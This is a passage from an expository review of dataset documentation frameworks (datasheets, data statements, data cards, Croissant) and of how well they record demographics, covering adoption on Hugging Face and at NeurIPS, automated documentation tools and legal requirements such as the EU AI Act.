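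*Did they answer?* (2021), which presents a dataset about witnesses' answers in US congressional hearings, states "No information was collected" for the age, gender, race and first language of the Mechanical Turk workers it recruited. The person who developed the guidelines gave all of these details about herself. Readers can therefore tell that the workers were never asked, and that their details were not withheld for privacy or lost. The gap was avoidable, since the workers were available to ask.

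McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman (2024), in *Data Statements*, describe revising the 2018 data statement form after a workshop with people who had tried to use it and a comparison with datasheets. In a template from the workshop, *datastatement template*, the entry for race and ethnicity adds the condition "according to locally appropriate categories".

The third and current version of the data statement has 17 parts. McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) explain how to complete it in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, which uses three levels of instruction. Plain imperatives are mandatory, "should" marks strong advice, and "we recommend" marks one good option among several.

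Under this system, authors must state when people produced the data and when the team collected it, because category definitions change. They must also list the labels instead of writing "all races", and say whether they are self-reported or estimated. They should use categories and definitions that the community being described considers appropriate. For data without self-reports, the guide recommends using studies of a similar population, such as surveys of Wikipedia editors, rather than software that guesses gender from names.

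The guide also asks authors who include synthetic text to describe the people whose language was used to train the system that generated it, if they can find out. Few could do so for text from a commercial chatbot, because the companies disclose so little.

Under one compulsory rule, authors must protect privacy by reporting demographics for the dataset as a whole instead of attaching them to individuals. That is sensible for a public document, but a team that applied the same rule to its data files could not evaluate subgroups for fairness.

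### Data cards

Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson developed the form in *Data Cards* (2022) over two years at Google, working with 12 teams to write 22 cards. They wanted lawyers and product managers to be able to use it, as well as engineers. A card consists of blocks, each with a title, a question and a space for the answer, and the template covers 31 themes. Google Research has since put the template online in *The Data Cards Playbook*.

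Data cards cover a subject at three levels of detail, which Pushkarna and colleagues call telescopes, periscopes and microscopes. In their example, sensitive attributes, the telescope is a list from which the author selects every attribute in the dataset: race, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status, geography, language, sexual orientation, religion, age, culture, disability, and experience or seniority, with space for others. The periscope records whether the team collected each attribute intentionally, or did not collect it but it could be inferred from the data. The microscope explains why the dataset includes the attribute and how this might affect its use.

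The author then gives each attribute's source and collection method, the number of people or items with each label, and any known correlations and risks. The question about intention is valuable because it covers information nobody meant to record. For example, a set of CVs without a gender column still contains first names, and its creators would have to mention that.

The template has fields for the number of annotators, their expertise, the cost of their work and how the team selected them. Separate fields show the distribution of annotators' languages, locations and genders. The template has no fields for age or race, so a team that followed it exactly could not show the interaction between age and politics that *Who and What?* found in offensiveness ratings.

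One of the paper's two case studies concerns a dataset of 100,000 marked regions in 30,000 images, which annotators had labelled with perceived gender and perceived age range. The team noted in the dataset's card that nearly 40% of the age labels were "unknown", and reviewers could not tell whether this was acceptable. It turned out to be fairly typical for such data, because 30% of the regions covered less than 1% of the image and the people in them were presumably too small to judge. The team added a section on the size of the regions, without which the percentage could have worried readers without explaining the problem.

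### Shorter and specialised forms

Gebru and colleagues expect some organisations to choose formats that fit their routines better but record less than a datasheet. Their examples are an early version of Google's data cards and the Dataset Nutrition Label, which Holland and colleagues proposed in 2018 and modelled on food labels. The label summarises a dataset in modules, such as its origins and statistics on its variables, and can compare variables with outside data such as a census. A reader can quickly see how the values in a race column are distributed, but the label is less suited to explaining who chose those values, because statistics can't show that.

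Other researchers have adapted the datasheet to particular kinds of data. CrowdWorkSheets, by Díaz and colleagues (2022), covers what the datasheet mostly omits about annotators, including who they were, whether their backgrounds might have affected their labels and what the team did when annotators disagreed. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues, who reviewed the 220 speech datasets, wrote additional questions for speech, such as how a team chose which groups of speakers to focus on. Healthsheet, by Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022), adapts the datasheet to health data.

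### The three forms compared

| | Datasheet (2020 text) | Data statement (version 3, 2024) | Data card (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data subjects | Any groups the dataset identifies, and their sizes | Age, gender, race or ethnicity, socioeconomic status, first language, proficiency, number of people, disordered speech or sign | Any of 12 listed attributes or others, with the distribution of each |
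| Annotators | Type of worker and pay | Much the same list as for data subjects, plus relevant training | Number, expertise, cost, language, location, gender |
| Source of the label | Observed, reported or inferred, for the data in general | Self-reported or estimated | Source and method for each attribute |
| Definition of categories | How the creators identified the groups | Full list of labels, with locally appropriate definitions | A general section for defining terms |
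| Missing data | What is missing and why, except for deliberate removals | A statement that it is missing | Fields collected but excluded, fields redacted, and how the team filled gaps |
| Version history | Plans for updates, corrections and old versions | Version and date of both dataset and statement | Current version, dates, and changes since earlier versions |

Of the three, only the data card has a place to list fields that a team collected but left out. FHIBE's creators could use it to record that they asked about disability but published only summary statistics. A data statement can include the same information, but nothing in the format prompts authors to say whether they left a field out or never collected it.

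None of the forms includes a list of races or genders. The datasheet leaves the choice of attributes to the author, with age and gender as examples. The data statement names the attributes but leaves the categories to the author and the community. The data card has a list of attributes to select from, then blank columns for the labels. If FairFace and RFW both had data cards, both cards would list "race" as an attribute and give a number of Indian faces. A reader would have to consult the descriptions of sources and methods to learn that FairFace based the label on appearance and RFW on nationality.

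### One face dataset, two answers

Andrews and colleagues published a complete datasheet with *A View From Somewhere* (2023), their collection of judgements about which of three faces looks least like the others. The datasheet contains much more information than most datasets provide, including the dates of the work, the annotators' pay of $15 an hour, the rules for excluding careless annotators, and the details that annotators agreed to publish.

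Andrews and colleagues answer the subpopulation question in one sentence. They say the dataset includes each annotator's age, nationality, ancestry and gender identity, but do not mention the people in the photographs. This is strictly correct, because the published files refer to the images by number and have no demographic labels for the faces. But the team had used such labels to choose the faces, which affects what anyone can conclude from the judgements.

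The information is elsewhere in the same datasheet, mostly under a question about whether the dataset is a sample of something larger. Combining it gives an answer like this:

> The dataset involves two groups of people. The first is the people in 4,921 photographs from FFHQ, a collection of Flickr faces. A FairFace model guessed their ethnicity, and crowd workers judged their age and gender (male or female only) from the pictures. None of these labels came from the people pictured. The team sorted the faces into 56 combinations of these labels and sampled at random from each, so the mix does not match any real population. The second group is the annotators, 1,645 of whom made the main set of judgements between November 2021 and February 2022. They reported their own age, gender identity, nationality and ancestry. They could live anywhere but had to pass a short English test. A table gives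 the number in each group.

The longer answer required no new research. Its main advantage is that readers can see that the annotators' labels were self-reported, while those for the faces were inferred or ascribed. Andrews and colleagues do warn that the face labels came from algorithms and annotators and that the selection may be demographically biased. But this warning appears under a question about future uses, so someone who read only the answer on subpopulations would miss it.

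Even the longer answer cannot include the error rate of the ethnicity labels, because nobody knows how the people in the photographs describe themselves. It could also go out of date, since Flickr users can ask for their pictures to be removed from FFHQ.

The datasheet also contains an error. Andrews and colleagues explain in the main paper that they kept faces with an apparent age over 19. According to the datasheet, they removed faces labelled over 19 to exclude minors, which would have left only children and teenagers. Their intention is obvious, but a program could not infer it from the datasheet. McMillan-Major and Bender suggest that authors have someone outside the project interview them, using each part of the form as a question. An interviewer might well have caught the error.

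### The case for one form

If every dataset came with the same form, a developer choosing between speech datasets could compare speakers' ages by looking in the same place on each one. At present the developer may have to search several sources for each dataset, as Nunes and colleagues did for gait data. Pushkarna and colleagues made comparability an explicit goal, and the tick-box questions in their template let an organisation filter a large collection of cards by attribute.

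A standard form would also help people who reuse data years later, when its creators may have forgotten the details or moved on. McMillan-Major and Bender want summaries to remain usable for 20 years or more, so they advise authors not to assume that readers know other datasets, and to include enough detail for the statement to make sense if links to its sources break. When a dataset combines earlier ones, authors link to the statement for each immediate source, which could prevent some of the information loss that occurs when people reuse data.

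A form can also improve a dataset if its creators read the questions while they can still change their plans. A fixed list helps because it includes questions they would not have thought of.

The evidence that writing a data card can change a dataset's design comes mainly from Google. One team there wrote the card for a dataset of Wikipedia biographies, used to test translation, after building the dataset. While discussing the card, the team realised that gender was hard to determine from the biographies. It settled on a definition of "perceived gender" based on gendered words in the text, and recorded its reasons for leaving out non-binary people. The documentation took about 20 hours, and rethinking the design delayed the project further. The team noted that some of the feedback would have been more useful at the design stage.

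Pushkarna and colleagues describe this evidence as qualitative and anecdotal. It covers two projects, and the people reporting it designed the template and helped write the cards. They did not compare these projects with others that used a different template or none, so we cannot tell whether the template helped or whether any serious conversation about the dataset would have had the same effect.

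They also found that standard forms create problems. Teams often copied a finished card for a similar dataset and edited it, which spread errors from the original and produced identical but inaccurate answers. Others deleted blocks that seemed irrelevant or wrote "N/A" when they were unsure. For demographics, writing "N/A" when unsure is worse than leaving a blank, because a reader may think the dataset contains no people.

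### The dispute over standard categories

A shared form makes figures for race easier to find, but not easier to compare. A next step would be to standardise the categories too, so that "Asian" had the same meaning in every dataset, but one objection is that no single list works everywhere.

*Text-Only Domain Adaptation for Low-Resource Medical ASR* (2026) describes ten volunteers who recorded medical speech in Hausa, a language of northern Nigeria and neighbouring countries. A table gives each speaker's state, region, sex, occupation and proficiency in Hausa. It has no column for race, and all ten would presumably have the same entry under the US categories. The table does show that eight speakers come from the north-east and only one from the north-west, the language's historical heartland, so a developer would know to test the system on north-western accents.

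The annotators in *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (2026), a dataset about warmth and competence, were mostly born in the United States (47.2%) or the United Kingdom (38.9%). Their race is given as White (73.6%), Asian (8.3%), Black (7.8%), Mixed (6.0%) or Other (4.1%). There is no Hispanic category, so readers cannot compare the Hispanic share of this group with US data, although almost half of the annotators were born there. "Asian" is also ambiguous, because in everyday use it tends to mean South Asian in Britain, while Americans often use it for people of East Asian descent.

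The other part of the objection is that a standard list treats race as a fixed property of people. But official lists change, and an international standard based on an older US version would already be out of date. Brazilians who declare themselves *parda* would have to choose a category with a different meaning. Andrews and colleagues add that many schemes allow only one label per person, which erases people of mixed descent, and that being assigned a label that contradicts one's identity can cause distress.

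Supporters of standard forms can reply that the standard should specify what creators must disclose about their categories, not which categories they use. Creators would report the answer options, the wording of the question, who chose the labels, when and in which country, and whether people could choose more than one. The data statement is already close to this, since authors must give the labels, their source and the relevant dates, and should use local categories.

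Disclosing the answer options works well when people have answered a question on a form. The Census Bureau's 2015 test suggests that two datasets of similar Armenian Americans could report different shares as White, and a reader might think that the datasets covered different kinds of people. With the options disclosed, the reader could see that only one form had a Middle Eastern or North African box. The reader still could not tell which of the people recorded as White would have ticked the extra box, so the disclosure prevents a false comparison without making a valid one possible.

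Documentation works less well for labels that observers assigned. Kärkkäinen and Joo reported FairFace's categories and voting rule, but they could not document how each worker decided where "East Asian" ended and "Southeast Asian" began. Khan and Fu could detect such differences only by training classifiers on the labels. A standard could at least require creators to publish how often annotators disagreed about each category, which would show where the boundaries were unclear.

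Leaving categories open also makes datasets harder to search, which is the bigger problem. A developer who wants every face dataset with at least 1,000 Black women cannot filter by labels that each team chose for itself. McMillan-Major and Bender's treatment of language suggests a compromise. Each language variety gets both a code from an international standard, such as "en-US", and a prose description, such as "English as spoken in Palo Alto, California". The code makes datasets searchable, and the prose adds detail.

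Race has no international code, but many countries have official lists of categories. Creators could give the name and year of the list they used, such as "US standard, 1997", along with the labels people chose and a description of anything the list does not cover. Software could then group datasets that used the same list and warn users about the others. A team that invented its own categories, as FairFace's did, would have to state that and could add a mapping to an official list.

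Age does not need this much flexibility, because a year is the same length in every country. A standard could require ages in years, or in nested bands when a small group needs more privacy. That would have prevented the mismatch in the Labeled Faces in the Wild datasheet, and it would make age comparable across datasets without requiring agreement about race.

Local categories also require a community to consult. A project that records Hausa speakers can ask them how they would describe themselves. *The ComMA Dataset V0.2* is a collection of comments. Asking Meitei and Bangla speakers could show which categories make sense, but not which ones apply to the people who wrote the comments.

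## How far the frameworks are followed and required

Datasheets, data statements and data cards are voluntary unless a platform, conference or law requires them. Most of the evidence on whether creators complete them comes from Hugging Face and the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

### Dataset cards on Hugging Face

Hugging Face gives anyone who uploads a dataset a template for a dataset card, with sections for description, structure, creation, considerations for use, and additional information. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) analysed every card on the platform as of 16 March 2023. Of 24,065 datasets, 14,011 had a card, but nearly half of those cards were empty, so only 7,433 datasets (31%) had a card with any text.

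Of the 100 most downloaded of these datasets, 86.0% had something in all five sections, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. Good documentation may attract users, but popular datasets may also attract people willing to document them.

A card can count as complete and still omit everything about the people involved. The researchers' program only checked whether any text followed each of the five section titles, so one sentence on why the team built the dataset would be enough for the creation section. The template has places to describe the annotators and to state whether the data reveals racial or ethnic origin, but no heading for the age, sex or race of the data subjects. A creator would most naturally mention an imbalance under considerations for use, as in one speech card, which includes a note that women usually made up less than half of the speakers. That section made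 up 2.1% of the words in the 100 most popular cards.

*CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) seems to misread the 2.1% figure. It cites the same study as showing that creators complete the responsible-AI sections of dataset cards less than 2% of the time, but the figure is a share of the text, not of the cards.

*The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) reports that 71.5% of the platform's 6,758 datasets had no card or an empty one in July 2022. Two researchers read a random sample of 321 of the remaining cards and found information about annotators in 12%, about the people who compiled the dataset in 21%, and about the source of the data in 18%. If datasets without a card had no such information elsewhere on the platform, only about 3% of all datasets described their annotators. The share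 that reported annotators' demographics would be at most that, because a mention of "crowd workers" counts as information about annotators.

The two studies seem to disagree about how often creators fill in the subheadings within each section. Yang, Liang and Zou report that creators filled in 14 of 17 subheadings more than half the time, while Oreamuno and colleagues found 10 of 19 empty in at least 57% of cards. The likely reason is that Yang, Liang and Zou counted a subheading only in cards that already had text in that section. Creators tend to finish the sections they start, but many leave whole sections empty.

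Both snapshots are out of date, as the platform was more than 20 times larger by early 2026 than in March 2023. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) covers 554,300 of its datasets, but it counts searchable tags instead of reading cards. Tags give the type of data, such as text or images, for 78.3% of datasets, the task for 12.9% and the language for 10.2%. Only the language tag gives any hint of who the people in a dataset are, and it does not apply to every dataset. There seems to be no newer count of how many cards describe people.

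### Papers that introduce datasets

*On the Readiness of Scientific Data Papers* (Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot, 2024) compared 4,041 papers from *Scientific Data* and *Data in Brief*, journals in which scientists of all kinds describe datasets, with 232 papers from the first three years (2021 to 2023) of the NeurIPS track for datasets and benchmarks. A language model searched each paper for the details that datasheets and similar forms cover, and any mention counted, however brief. The percentages exclude papers to which a detail does not apply, such as speech context for a dataset of soil samples.

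| What the paper describes | Data journals | NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on how far the data generalises | 8% | 65% |
| Social concerns, such as bias and privacy | 12% | 58% |
| Plans for maintenance | 0.4% | 54% |
| Speech context, such as dialect | 17% | 72% |
| Demographics of the people in the data | 64% | 38% |
| Background of the people who collected the data | 3.9% | 2.6% |
| Background of the annotators | 3.6% | 2.2% |

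NeurIPS papers were far ahead on the first four rows and behind on the three about people. The researchers' explanation for data subjects is that describing a group of patients is routine in medicine, and few NeurIPS papers are medical. For annotators, 2.2% is about five papers, even though NeurIPS encouraged authors to use the documentation frameworks and 91% of these papers had an attachment of that kind.

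Giner-Miguelez and colleagues conclude that recommending the frameworks is not enough. The choice of framework may be part of the problem, because datasheets have no question about annotators' demographics. But authors seem to supply what a publisher specifically requests. The journals ask in their guidelines about the purpose of the data and where it came from, and more than 95% of the journal papers covered both.

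The newest count of papers that report annotators' demographics is much higher than earlier ones. Arda and colleagues collected 602 papers about datasets on Hugging Face, mostly heavily downloaded ones, and used a language model to fill in 30 fields about each. Volunteers with experience in the area then checked 102 of the papers. Annotators' demographics appeared in 43% of the checked papers and, based on the model's answers alone, in 30% of the other 500.

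The 2.2% and 43% figures do not show a jump in reporting. The stricter count by Kunilovskaya and colleagues found annotators' ages for only 7.3% of recent annotation tasks in NLP papers. *CroissantMiner* has one free-text field for all demographics, so a remark that the annotators were native Hindi speakers could be enough to fill it. Popular datasets probably also come with better papers. Some entries for the 500 unchecked papers may have no basis in the papers themselves, since the models that Arda and colleagues tested tended to fill in fields that the paper did not cover.

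### Croissant

Cards and papers are prose, so a program cannot easily search them. The Croissant format solves this for the technical side of a dataset. Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues (2026) describe its four parts in *Croissant Baker*: general facts such as the name and licence, a list of files, the structure of the records in those files, and details for machine learning, such as which records are for training and which for testing. Croissant builds on Schema.org, a vocabulary that search engines already use.

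Suppose a face dataset has a column called "race" that contains numbers from 0 to 6. A program can use the Croissant file to find the column and identify its values as whole numbers. Nothing in the file's four parts shows whether the people in the photographs chose their own labels or strangers guessed them.

*A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format* (2024) introduced Croissant-RAI, an extension of the Croissant format for "responsible AI" (RAI). Arda and colleagues count 20 fields in it, drawn from datasheets, data statements, data cards and CrowdWorkSheets. One field is for annotators' demographics, but none is specifically for those of data subjects. The closest are the fields for personal and sensitive information and for known biases. The *Croissant RAI Specification* from MLCommons, the consortium that maintains the format, leaves its list of uses open to extension,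 so a field for data subjects could be added.

The demographic field is also only partly machine-readable, because software can find it in every file but the answer is ordinary text. A developer looking for datasets with annotators over 60 would still need a way to interpret answers such as "mostly retired teachers".

According to the Open Data Institute (ODI), over 800,000 datasets on Hugging Face now have Croissant metadata. Hugging Face, Kaggle and other platforms generate this metadata automatically from the uploaded files. It contains only the core fields, so the figure shows how widely the format has spread but not how many creators have written anything about people.

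### What NeurIPS requires

*Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) traces how NeurIPS has tightened its rules in steps since 2021, when its new track only encouraged authors to use a datasheet or similar form. In 2025 the track began requiring a Croissant file.

Almost all authors complied. Al Attrach and colleagues tried to download a Croissant file for each of the 497 papers accepted to the track in 2025 and succeeded for 426 (86%). Of the 71 failures, 69 were papers without a public link to a dataset, often because they presented a method or a testing procedure. Of the 425 papers with a public link, 423 had a file. The rule was easy to follow because about three-quarters of these datasets were on Hugging Face, which generates the file automatically. Even so, Arda and colleagues cite a survey in which 16% of authors reported trouble with submission, mainly with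 hosting data and producing metadata.

In May 2026 Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, announced that the file must also include responsible-AI fields. The platforms do not fill these in, so authors have to write them. The NeurIPS hosting guidelines list eight:

- the dataset's limitations
- its known or suspected biases
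- personal or sensitive information
- intended uses, with evidence that the data measures what it should
- social impact
- whether it contains synthetic data
- any datasets it derives from
- how the team collected, processed and labelled the data

Leaving them out can be grounds for rejection.

The NeurIPS guidelines do not require authors to report annotators' demographics. An earlier version included that field among 20 that authors were to complete "where relevant", but the final version cut the list to a minimum. Authors now have to describe the human teams involved in annotation, but they can do so without mentioning anyone's age or nationality.

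The requirements cover data subjects indirectly. Under biases, authors should discuss demographic skew and say which groups the dataset may over- or under-represent. The guidance on sensitive information mentions gender, age, language, culture, and political or religious beliefs, among others, but not race or ethnicity. An author could therefore meet the requirement by writing "women may be under-represented", without giving any numbers, a category scheme or the source of the labels.

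A NeurIPS validator also checks automatically whether the required fields are present, which a program can do reliably, while reviewers judge the quality of the answers. The rule is too new for anyone to have measured what authors wrote under it.

NeurIPS is stricter than most of its peers. Winata and colleagues compared conferences in 2025 and found that two other large machine-learning conferences, ICML and ICLR, required no datasheet or checklist for datasets. The main computer vision conferences, where many face datasets first appear, neither required nor promoted one, as far as the researchers could tell. The ACL venues have their checklist, but there was no clear jump in reporting when it was introduced.

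### Letting software write the documentation

Hugging Face users created more than 32,000 datasets a month in 2025, according to Arda and colleagues. Few creators enjoy writing documentation, and several teams have tried to automate it.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards*, built a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a project's paper and code repository. For each question, a language model predicts which sections are likely to contain the answer and drafts one. The system then searches for passages similar to the draft, and the model writes the final answer from those passages. People rated cards written by Claude 3 Opus at 7.28 for completeness, against 1.92 for cards written by humans, while accuracy was about the same (6.56 and 6.66). The rated cards described models, so the ratings are only indirect evidence about dataset cards.

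In *CroissantMiner*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best of the ranked systems, scoring 0.709 out of 1 for filling in all 30 fields from a paper after reading the whole paper once. Splitting the work between several steps or agents made the results worse with every model tested that way. Stronger models have come out since and would probably do better.

The main obstacle to documenting demographics is that the information is often missing from the paper, and better models will not change that. If nobody recorded the annotators' ages, a system can only report that they are missing, without guessing. Suppose 43 of 100 papers describe their annotators. A system that finds all 43 but also fills in the field for 10 of the other 57 produces 53 entries, of which about 19% are false and look the same to a reader as the true ones.

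Gebru and colleagues object to automation for a different reason. They wanted creators to think carefully about how they collect, distribute and maintain data, and they argue that automated documentation works against this. On their view, an automated datasheet could be completely accurate and still fail, because nobody on the team had to ask whether the dataset included enough older people.

The argument for reflection is strongest for datasets still being planned, when a question can still change what the team collects. There is little evidence that this happens, mostly Google's account of two data cards. Reflection cannot change what was collected for a dataset that is already public, but a program could gather the facts scattered across its paper, website and code repository so the next user need not repeat the search. A program could also draft documentation for the many datasets whose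 creators would never have written any.

Arda and colleagues propose a compromise: the software drafts the fields and marks the doubtful ones, and the authors correct them. Their own data suggests a weakness in this plan, because the corrected answers seem to depend on which model wrote the draft. The volunteers who produced the correct answers had started from drafts by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team then had people check 10 of the papers again, starting from drafts by GPT-5.4. Measured against the new answers, GPT-5.4's score on those papers rose from 0.673 to 0.930 and Sonnet 4.5's fell from 0.824 to 0.634.

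People who check a draft evidently tend to accept it, even when another draft would have led them to a different answer. The effect is probably smaller for a dataset's own authors, who know what they did, but an author rushing to meet a deadline may be no more critical than a volunteer.

Croissant Baker, the tool by Al Attrach and colleagues, avoids the problem by automating less. It reads files on the user's own computer, which suits hospitals that are not allowed to upload patient records, and uses fixed rules to work out their structure. In tests, the data types it identified matched existing descriptions 97–100% of the time. The user has to supply facts that are not in the files, such as intended uses and limitations. The researchers state that datasheets and data cards remain necessary for describing how a team collected its data and chose its participants.

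### Scoring the documentation

Winata and colleagues think the forms are too weak, since a careful answer and a vague one count the same on a yes-or-no checklist. They propose DataRubrics, which rates a dataset paper on ten dimensions, including its data sources, annotators, annotation guidelines, quality checks and languages. The raters, who can be people or language models, choose from defined labels, explain each choice and point to the passage that supports it.

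Experts rated 100 papers submitted to the NeurIPS track between 2022 and 2024. A second expert reviewed each set of ratings, but when the team rechecked 100 of the ratings with the help of a language model, 26% were wrong. Many errors concerned whether people or models had done the labelling. If experts often cannot tell from a paper whether the annotators were human, it is not surprising that readers know so little about the annotators' backgrounds.

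The description of the annotator dimension in DataRubrics states that papers should give annotators' demographics and expertise. None of the ten dimensions covers the demographics of data subjects, apart from the languages they use, so a face dataset could apparently do well without any information about whose faces it contains.

It is also unclear whether scores would change behaviour. Similar shares of accepted and rejected NeurIPS submissions had annotation guidelines. Winata and colleagues take this as a sign that the track's standards influence even the papers it rejects, but it could mean that reviewers gave the guidelines little weight. A published score might correct that, but it would also reward authors for collecting personal details even when the task does not need them, which Kunilovskaya and colleagues advise against. A rater who has only the paper cannot detect a confident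 but false description.

### Legal duties

None of the main laws on AI training data requires a demographic table for every dataset. Article 10 of the EU AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, comes closest. Training, validation and test data for these systems must be relevant and sufficiently representative, with suitable statistical properties for the people the provider intends the system to be used on. Providers must also look for gaps in the data and for biases that could lead to discrimination.

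In practice the article creates a need for demographic information, because a company can hardly show that its data represents Spanish job applicants if it knows nothing about the applicants in the data. But the article does not list attributes or categories, or require details of the annotators' backgrounds. The limits on sensitive data also apply, so the provider may not be able to publish the ethnicity labels it uses.

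The Act's rules on technical documentation mention datasheets, which must describe the training data's origin, scope and main characteristics, and how the provider selected and labelled it. The documentation must also give the system's accuracy for specific groups of people. This documentation is for regulators, not the public, but the instructions for customers should include performance for specific groups where appropriate. An employer might therefore learn that a tool works less well for older applicants but not how many older people were in the training data.

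These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 at the earliest. They apply to the system's provider, not to the researchers who published a dataset it used. A provider that relies on public data may have to reconstruct details that the original team could easily have recorded.

Under a separate rule, companies that have released a new general-purpose model (the kind behind chatbots) in the EU since August 2025 must publish a summary of the content they trained it on. They have until August 2027 to do this for models released earlier. The European Commission's template covers the types and amount of data, the languages, the main public datasets, the websites that contributed most, and the use of customers' data and synthetic data. It does not require a breakdown by age, sex or race, either of the people in the data or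 of the annotators. The summary may still help indirectly, because readers can look up the documentation of the public datasets it names.

California's AB 2013 has required something similar since 1 January 2026. Developers of generative AI systems available to Californians must post a summary of their training datasets, including the sources, approximate number of data points, types of labels, collection dates, and whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information. A developer can answer "yes" on personal information without saying whose it is.

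The most detailed requests for demographic information are voluntary. In December 2024, STANDING Together, an international project on bias in health data, published 29 recommendations, 18 for people who document datasets and 11 for people who use them. It asks those documenting a dataset to describe which groups the data includes, how attributes such as ethnicity were recorded and categorised, and what is missing. It asks users to identify the groups that a system might serve badly and test how well it works for them. Following the recommendations would fill many of the gaps that the medical audits found, though they cover annotators less thoroughly than patients.

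A general standard is at an earlier stage. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) draws on a September 2025 "Proposed Zero Draft", which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote as a starting point for a standard on documenting datasets and models. The draft includes a template for each, but following it is voluntary. The STANDING Together recommendations are also voluntary unless a journal, funder or regulator requires them, just as NeurIPS required Croissant.
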